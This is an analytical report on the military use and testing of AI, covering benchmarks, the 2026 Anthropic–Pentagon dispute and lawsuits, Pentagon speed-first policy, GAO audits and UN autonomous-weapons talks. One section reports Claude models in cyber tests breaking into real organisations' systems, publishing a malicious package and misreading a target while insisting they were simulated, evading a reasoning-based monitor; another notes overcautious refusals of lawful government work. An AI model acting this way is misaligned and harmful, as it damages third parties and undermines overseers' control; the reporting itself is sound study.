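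The third test concerns how people use the output. Language models can invent reasons for a recommendation, and these can make users more likely to accept a wrong one. The wording of a forecast also matters, since "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future. Probasco and colleagues would prefer the system to report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. That wording would prompt an officer to ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar.

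They recommend that commanders set conditions for using a system and withdraw it when circumstances change. Operators would need a qualification, units would need regular certification, and each unit would have an AI safety officer who records failures. They also suggest that units share performance data with testing experts, as does CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*. This is important because a safety officer in the field is unlikely to discover that one sentence in the instructions has doubled the rate of aggressive recommendations.

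### The case for military benchmarks

Specialised benchmarks could find such problems before a system reaches a military unit. Jensen and colleagues argue that buyers and overseers need evidence of how a model behaves in the kind of decision it will inform, because its behaviour in one area may not carry over to another. For example, Gemini and GLM, a Chinese model, both advised against cooperating on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but in a crisis GLM was among the most forceful models, while Gemini was the model that most often chose not to escalate.

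For questions without an agreed answer, they recommend asking each one several times, shuffling the options, varying the country and letting the model reject every option. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time. These methods show how stable a model's advice is and what changes it, but not whether the advice is good.

Other benchmarks test knowledge of military rules and doctrine, which is easier to mark. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on US doctrine, including the law of war, and found systematic failures. Park, In and colleagues (2026) consider existing work on military language models fragmented, and in *SALUTE* they built a test from doctrine and defence news. A model that fails such tests is probably unsuitable for a headquarters, but passing them is weak evidence that it can plan.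 In MA-Bench, models met 72 per cent of the requirements about constraints on an operation but only 31 per cent of those about what the commander still needed to find out.

As with weapons, a test result applies only to the version tested. Jensen and colleagues want each system tested separately as a military would use it, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Those tests would need repeating often because new models come out quickly. Payne published results for GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and by October Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were already testing GPT-6 Astra.

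## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its language model, Claude, was not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon's main reply was that this was not for a supplier to decide. Anthropic lost its military business over the disagreement, which also led to two lawsuits. The courts have so far reached opposite results in them.

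### How the negotiations failed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Much of the later correspondence became public through the lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the sequence of events. Anthropic's rules were looser for Pentagon users than for ordinary customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon worked under these terms for about two years. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

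That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive military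 purchases. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The war with Iran began the following morning. The military fought it with Anthropic's products still running on its classified systems, despite the alleged security threat, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

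The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

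### Anthropic's argument

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," meaning weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle. He also called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to help make its models more reliable for such uses, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

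He also objected on grounds of oversight, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon can't be relied on to exercise critical judgement as professional troops do every day, unless it has guardrails that don't yet exist. A better model would answer the first objection but not necessarily this one, because someone would still have to set limits on the weapon and notice when it went wrong.

Anthropic based its claim on its own training and testing. In an email to Michael on 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from understanding how these models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from second-guessing how the military runs its operations. A developer sees its model fail in far more situations than any one customer does. Anthropic also argued that a mistake could have grave consequences.

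Amodei objected to mass surveillance on different grounds, arguing mainly that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government is already allowed to buy.

Anthropic also argued that its limits did little to hinder the military. It said that, to its knowledge, they had not slowed adoption, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. If the Pentagon wanted a supplier without such limits, Anthropic said it would help it to switch. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer made a similar point in court in May, saying that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

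Amodei's statement contains no failure rate and doesn't distinguish between kinds of weapon, so the prohibition covered a warship's missile defences as well as a weapon that finds and attacks people in a city. Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason for its position, telling the court that removing limits it considered essential would contradict its "deeply held values".

### The government's argument

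The government's first argument was about lawful authority. Congress makes the laws of war binding on American forces, and the president and the officials he appoints decide how to fight within them. Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His language was heated, but the worry is reasonable. If every supplier banned a different set of lawful uses, a commander would need to know the contract terms for each piece of software before giving an order.

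Even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the Pentagon could not have put Claude straight into a weapon, because the testing and approval rules in Directive 3000.09 would still have applied. Anthropic's prohibition therefore added a company rule to an existing government one. It adds protection mainly if the government rule is weak. There are some grounds for thinking it is, since the directive sets no maximum failure rate, allows waivers and was under revision in 2026.

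The third argument was about depending on a supplier in wartime. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He called the model a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors for Anthropic. He also wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, the arrangement would have been useless in an emergency.

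Michael's other example was a comment to another contractor in which an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. The government also cited the commercial version of Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there is no sign of malice, but safeguards meant for the public did interfere with lawful government work.

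Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer worried about the uncertainty for military operations when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it.

### Whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model

Some of these fears are about facts that engineers can check. In court, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company can't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, engineers have to replace it entirely with a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test first. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

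By the summer, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that the company might secretly train its views into a future version before delivering it. That risk would have remained even if Anthropic had signed the contract.

Tests could easily miss such a change. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in 100,000, a tester who tried 3,000 prompts at random would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. But tests could miss a change like this in any supplier's model, and Judge Lin found no basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own. She also noted that the government kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban and later discussed using the company's new model, Mythos, for sensitive work. It would be strange for the government to do either if it suspected Anthropic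 of sabotage.

Even without a back door, a supplier can refuse to deliver the next version, which matters when models go out of date within months, or sue over a breach of contract. These are ordinary commercial risks, and a military can reduce them by keeping a second supplier ready.

### Who should decide

Trials could at least partly answer the factual question of whether Claude can reliably control a particular weapon, but neither side published any. Hegseth did not tell Anthropic that it was wrong about its model, so the two may have disagreed less about the facts than it appeared from their public statements. An officer could believe that no current language model belongs in a weapon and still want the Pentagon to make that decision, and someone who thought Claude would do the job well could defend a company's right not to sell it for that purpose.

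It is also unclear whether the Pentagon wanted to do anything that the limits forbade. Participants in a Lawfare discussion asked whether it had a real use in mind or was making a symbolic point. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, answered that one could never rule out decisions driven by personality with this administration. But a military may reasonably want to keep an option open before it has a plan to use it. If an enemy fielded autonomous weapons first, the military would not want to start contract talks in the middle of a war.

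A contract is a poor way to settle this. If Amodei is right about frontier models in general, a rival's model is probably not reliable enough either, and Anthropic's refusal changes only which unreliable model the military could use. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford, contracts can't replace rules that keep pace with AI in war. A law or a stricter directive would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and wouldn't depend on the conscience of one company's management.

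The ban on fully autonomous weapons also did not cover a use that was already common, in which software such as Maven recommends strikes and people formally approve them. Claude's role there fell outside the ban, however little time people had to check the recommendations.

### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that are challenged in different courts. Challenges under the older law, known as Section 3252, go to an ordinary federal court, and Anthropic sued in California. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

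| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Suspends the government-wide ban and the Section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | California | Rules the ban and the Section 3252 designation illegal |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act, by 2 votes to 1 |

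Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Some of the best evidence of retaliation came from Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a greater risk. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticising it publicly. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

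The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

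Much of that case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The 2018 act covers people who sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, whatever the motive. It therefore looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant subversive acts carried out by deception, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, agrees with her. Frazier (2026) also agrees in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objecting that the majority relied on a dictionary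 when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The courts also disagree about why the government acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's speech, and the D.C. Circuit to its refusal of contract terms, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The timing fits both explanations, because Anthropic refused the terms and Amodei made his public statement on the same day. Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

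For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the wider ban is illegal under Lin's ruling. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal against that ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the supply-chain case, arguing that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The judges had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that they would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

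### Other suppliers and outside experts

Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The deal allegedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost, so his word alone is not enough to judge the safety layer. Hegseth's January order required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would deal only with companies that accepted this. A supplier that accepts this clause lets the customer decide how to use its models, but does not show that they are fit for autonomous weapons.

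Employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. These numbers don't measure expert opinion on weapons, because the groups included free-speech advocates, Catholic theologians and trade associations, many of which had reasons to worry about the government's power over companies whatever they thought of Claude.

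In October former national-security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, urged the court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), a less sympathetic commentary from the Takshashila Institution, argued that Anthropic had helped cause its own problem. The company had long warned that frontier AI was powerful enough to need strict controls, and the government used the same reasoning to deny a private company control over it.

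### Models that broke into real systems

New evidence about the reliability of Claude models appeared after the ban. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to attack a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told there was no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open.

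During a test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

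In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their task and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently.

The incidents are arguably relevant to weapons because a weapon also has to work out what is real and what it is allowed to attack. Opus 4.7 hit the wrong target because of a shared name, and an AI agent choosing targets from a database could make the same mistake. The incidents also show that a low average failure rate can hide a much higher rate under particular conditions. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 test records, and they involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But when it recreated the conditions of such a test, with no solution inside the permitted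 systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Testing before release had not revealed behaviour this serious because none of the tests combined those conditions. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning and classed the targets as simulated.

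However, these were general-purpose models working alone for 10 to 34 hours, with instructions to attack something and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Nobody had told them which systems were off limits. A missile that recognises ships runs different software and cannot reason its way to a new target. The results therefore have little relevance to most of the autonomous weapons now in use, and more to a future system in which a language model plans and carries out attacks by itself. They are most relevant to offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's own rules for the Pentagon allowed.

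One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, the same month Amodei wrote to Michael about how Anthropic's models fail. Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August. This makes his warning about reliability more credible, but it also gives the Pentagon a reason to test models itself rather than rely on a developer to know its model's limits.

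## The Pentagon's 2026 push for faster adoption

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued a six-page memo, now known as the AI Acceleration Strategy, in which Hegseth ordered the whole US military to become an "AI-first" force. One paragraph ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use", the term Anthropic refused to accept. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how closely an AI system does what its users intend. The strategy covers both software that drafts emails, for which this may well be true, and software that ranks targets, for which it may well be false.

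### The January strategy

Hegseth wrote that the military can't rely on models that are "months or years old". He told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat deployment within 30 days as a primary criterion when they choose future models. Under this wording, the office must be able to deploy models that quickly, but it doesn't have to deploy every new one.

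The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in a statute. Some of these requirements probably should be waived. For example, software needs a security approval called an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network, and Hegseth wants offices to accept one another's approvals instead of repeating the work. The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress has written into law, but the memo lists no other exceptions, and much of the Pentagon's testing policy, including Directive 3000.09, is not in a statute.

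It is unclear whether Hegseth considers testing an obstacle or wants to remove obstacles that delay it. He promised to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and test and evaluation, among other things. He clearly wants to hire more AI experts, so he may also want testers to be able to finish sooner. But the same sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which seems to count testing among those policies. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he used similar wording and called such barriers "operational risks". The board could use its power to waive either a duplicate form or a safety test.

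The CDAO must now track how quickly its main projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. Usage and mission impact will largely determine which AI efforts get money, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. However, high usage doesn't show that a system is reliable. An analyst who accepts 1,000 targets in an hour is a heavy user whether or not the targets are real. In June the Pentagon claimed that AI use had risen 1,775 per cent, to nearly 19 times the earlier level, according to Fortune's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how often the output was right. Mission impact could be a better measure if someone checks the results.

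The strategy also redefines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Hegseth's version calls for models that have no ideological "tuning" and whose suppliers don't limit lawful military use. Neither change would make a model less likely to misidentify a target.

### The case for speed

Hegseth argued in a November 2025 speech that the Pentagon should accept more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk", according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Acquisition risk is roughly the chance that the Pentagon buys something that wastes money or doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that forces fail or die in combat, which may be higher while they wait for better equipment. For instance, AI got threat intelligence to some American aircrews much sooner, and another year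 of testing would have left them with the slower system.

Ordinary procurement is also too slow for AI. Suppliers release new language models every few months, so a year-long approval process would guarantee that soldiers never used a current one. Keeping an old model can be riskier than replacing it. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its models' break-ins, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5, so a customer that waited a year to replace Mythos 5 would have kept the more dangerous model. But an update can also make a model worse at the one task a particular unit uses it for.

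The administration's other main reason is rivalry. Emil Michael, who oversees the CDAO, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If a rival's staff plans strikes in minutes and an American staff takes hours, the Americans could lose no matter how well they have tested their software. This argument is much stronger for AI in general than for the 30-day rule, since a model that is two months newer seems unlikely to decide many battles.

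Supporters also expect the military to learn by using AI. The strategy calls for putting tools in operators' hands and "gathering feedback within days not years". Ukraine's experience supports this for faults that crews can see, such as a drone that loses its target under jamming. However, a staff officer who gets a fluent but wrong summary may never notice the error, and so can't report it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April review of AI purchases at four federal agencies, found that none of them, including the Pentagon, was systematically collecting lessons learned. Pentagon officials told GAO that department policy did not require it. The missing lessons concerned matters such as data rights and testing terms in contracts, rather than performance in battle. The Pentagon agreed to change its policy.

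### The June memorandum

President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon and replaces a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first".

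NSPM-11 has four "pillars", including adoption, adaptation and accountability. Adoption requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source AI to military and intelligence work. Accountability means commanders and agency heads remain responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law.

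The fourth pillar, assurance, requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Reliability has its usual engineering meaning. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended conditions, so it covers the distribution shift that hurt Maven's models in the Philippines. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct it. Agencies must test for reliability, but the memorandum, like Directive 3000.09, sets no failure rate. The pillar also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter a system the military depends on. This risk was one of the Pentagon's complaints against Anthropic.

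Agencies can adopt AI quickly without giving up assurance if they can evaluate each model properly before deploying it. A computer can put 3,000 questions to a language model overnight, but judging the answers takes longer. If an expert needs ten minutes for each answer, 3,000 answers take 500 hours, or about three people working full time for 30 days. That is manageable for one use of the model. For 50 uses, each with its own questions, the Pentagon would need nearly 150 experts every time it adopted a new model. It could reduce that number by automating some of the marking or testing only the riskier uses thoroughly, but it would still need far more evaluators than a single office is likely to have.

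The timetable also put adoption first. The 30-day target dates from January, while the memorandum gave officials until 3 October (120 days) to submit standard methods for testing AI. Military staff could therefore have used several generations of models before the methods existed. The methods first go to White House officials for review and may remain classified. Officials also had to plan an AI test range for national security, but only if Congress provides the money.

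### Whether evaluation has kept pace

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that the Pentagon was right to remove barriers, many of which should have gone long ago, but that more is needed. In their view, military advantage comes from using a technology widely and well, not from getting the newest version first, and wide use requires evaluators, trained operators and clear policies. Without these, they expect AI use to stay limited to a handful of enthusiastic offices.

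Their technical argument is that the Pentagon designed its testing for software that does one task and stays fixed, whereas language models do many tasks and change constantly. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 60 days and the Pentagon deploys each one 30 days after its release. A 90-day evaluation that began on the day of release would end just as the next model replaced the one being tested.

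Kane and Chaudhry also think rushed evaluation could slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. This is plausible, and the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis is an example. But they also warn that operators may defer to a model that presents precise coordinates in confident prose, and those operators would keep using it.

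Some of Kane and Chaudhry's evidence is weaker. They cite a benchmark on which roughly 27 to 85 per cent of frontier models' answers to short factual questions contained made-up information, but the figures come from an April 2025 paper, and suppliers have since replaced those models several times. They also attribute the 30-day deadline for new models to NSPM-11, when it is in the January strategy. They write that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance, but the memorandum assigns the assurance strategy and test methods to named officials, including the secretary of war and the director of the National Security Agency. They are right that it directs no money to the work.

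The January strategy named seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from drone swarm tactics to office software, and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration with its intended users. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed this July deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status, though it had announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network, in June. The number of suppliers with frontier models cleared for the most secret networks rose from one to eight on 1 May, but Kane and Chaudhry see no matching growth in the staff or equipment to evaluate the models.

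### Cuts to the testing office

The Pentagon cut its main independent testing office before it adopted the strategy. For more than four decades, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen the trials that show whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered the cut on 27 May 2025. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered rapid deployment of the best systems. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

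Reports differ on the size of the cut because they use different baselines. The office was authorised to have 126 civilians but employed 82, plus 12 military staff. Hegseth capped it at 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, which cut authorised civilian posts by 76 per cent, civilians actually employed by 63 per cent, and the whole staff by about half. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45 positions, according to Defense News.

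In June 2026, GAO reviewed the effects of the cuts. The office oversaw 237 to 266 programmes a year from 2021 to 2024, but only 173 in 2025. Part of the fall came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the cuts. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to oversee, often outside their expertise. One of the directorates the office closed had dealt with emerging technologies.

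In February 2026 the office was also overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts under the Pentagon's faster route for buying weapons, known as the middle tier of acquisition. GAO reported that staff feared the armed services could use this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that former senior defence officials thought the cuts could speed up fielding but would reduce independent oversight. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will waste far more money than the cuts save. Either could be right, since the savings depend on whether the office mostly duplicated other people's work. Hegseth's memo says it did, but the published accounts of the internal review don't show how the reviewers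 reached that conclusion. GAO's earlier work suggests that people often blame testing for delays caused by unrealistic plans. If so, a smaller office won't speed up fielding by much.

GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not identify a case of this. The lack of a case is only mildly reassuring, because an office that examines fewer programmes will also find fewer faults. If 5 per cent of programmes had a serious hidden fault and the office caught half of the faults in the programmes it oversees, it would find about seven among 265 programmes and about four among 173, even if the quality of the weapons had not changed.

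### GAO's audit of responsible AI

A second GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, deals with AI directly and examines whether the Pentagon has followed its own guidance on responsible AI. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, including reliability. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense added six "tenets" for putting the principles into practice: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a responsible-AI ecosystem, and the AI workforce. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes.

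The tenets were never binding. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they come from a memo rather than a department instruction, though the Pentagon had signalled that staff should follow them.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025 and reports the main answers:

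| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance provide for an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or started to |

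The first two answers are the most worrying. If a project's requirements don't mention snow, a target detector that fails in snow can still pass its tests. Without monitoring, nobody will notice if a system that worked at first gets worse when conditions change.

The answers about risk are harder to interpret. The six offices that found risks may have looked carefully, while the four that found none may have had safer projects or may not have looked. Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, so when an official did not know about monitoring, the decision might still have been a year away.

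The audit also found that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such projects, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, four years after the plan, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had problems the council could have helped with. The Marine Corps reported that the tools for responsible AI did not run on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and algorithms.

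GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter setting out its responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email to both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. The Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked about its plans.

### What the audit can show about reliability

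GAO acknowledges that its survey is too small and selective to describe the Pentagon as a whole. The department counted 378 AI projects in February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. If GAO had picked its ten projects at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 12 and 74 per cent, or roughly 46 to 279 of the 378 projects. GAO did not pick them at random, so the true share may lie outside that range.

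The survey ended almost five months before Hegseth signed the strategy, so its answers can't show that the strategy weakened oversight. Almost all of the survey also took place while the council was not meeting, and some projects may have improved since. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but that was only two months after the strategy. The low staffing and unfinished work are more recent, and they suggest that the Pentagon was poorly prepared to check a faster flow of new models.

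The audit also can't show that any fielded system is unreliable, because GAO asked officials about their procedures and did not measure how often the systems failed. Following all six tenets doesn't guarantee a target detector that works in fog, and a team that ignored them might still have built an excellent one. The answers do show that some teams may be unable to tell whether their systems are reliable. The seven teams that expect to monitor their systems should eventually have the error rates to find out.

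## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is American policy, so an American administration can rewrite it, whereas a treaty would bind many countries. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that now has 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them.

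The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The final phrase let governments negotiate the wording without first deciding whether it would become a treaty or a voluntary code. The mandate ran out in 2026. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September and sent it to the convention's Review Conference in November.

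### What the experts drafted

The most detailed public draft is the *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It describes these systems as weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the type of target beforehand.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said on the last day of the talks that the final definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count because it has an automatic mode. The definition excludes attacks on a particular formation that the operators have chosen, but it includes weapons that search for any target of a given class. Under the US directive, nearly the same distinction determines which weapons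 need senior review. Terminal guidance on a Ukrainian drone would probably fall outside the definition, and so would Maven and Lavender, which recommend targets for people to approve.

The December draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and listed ways for governments to achieve this. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself. It should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. Governments should also test it in realistic simulations and take steps against automation bias. Like the American and British rules, the draft set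 no maximum failure rate.

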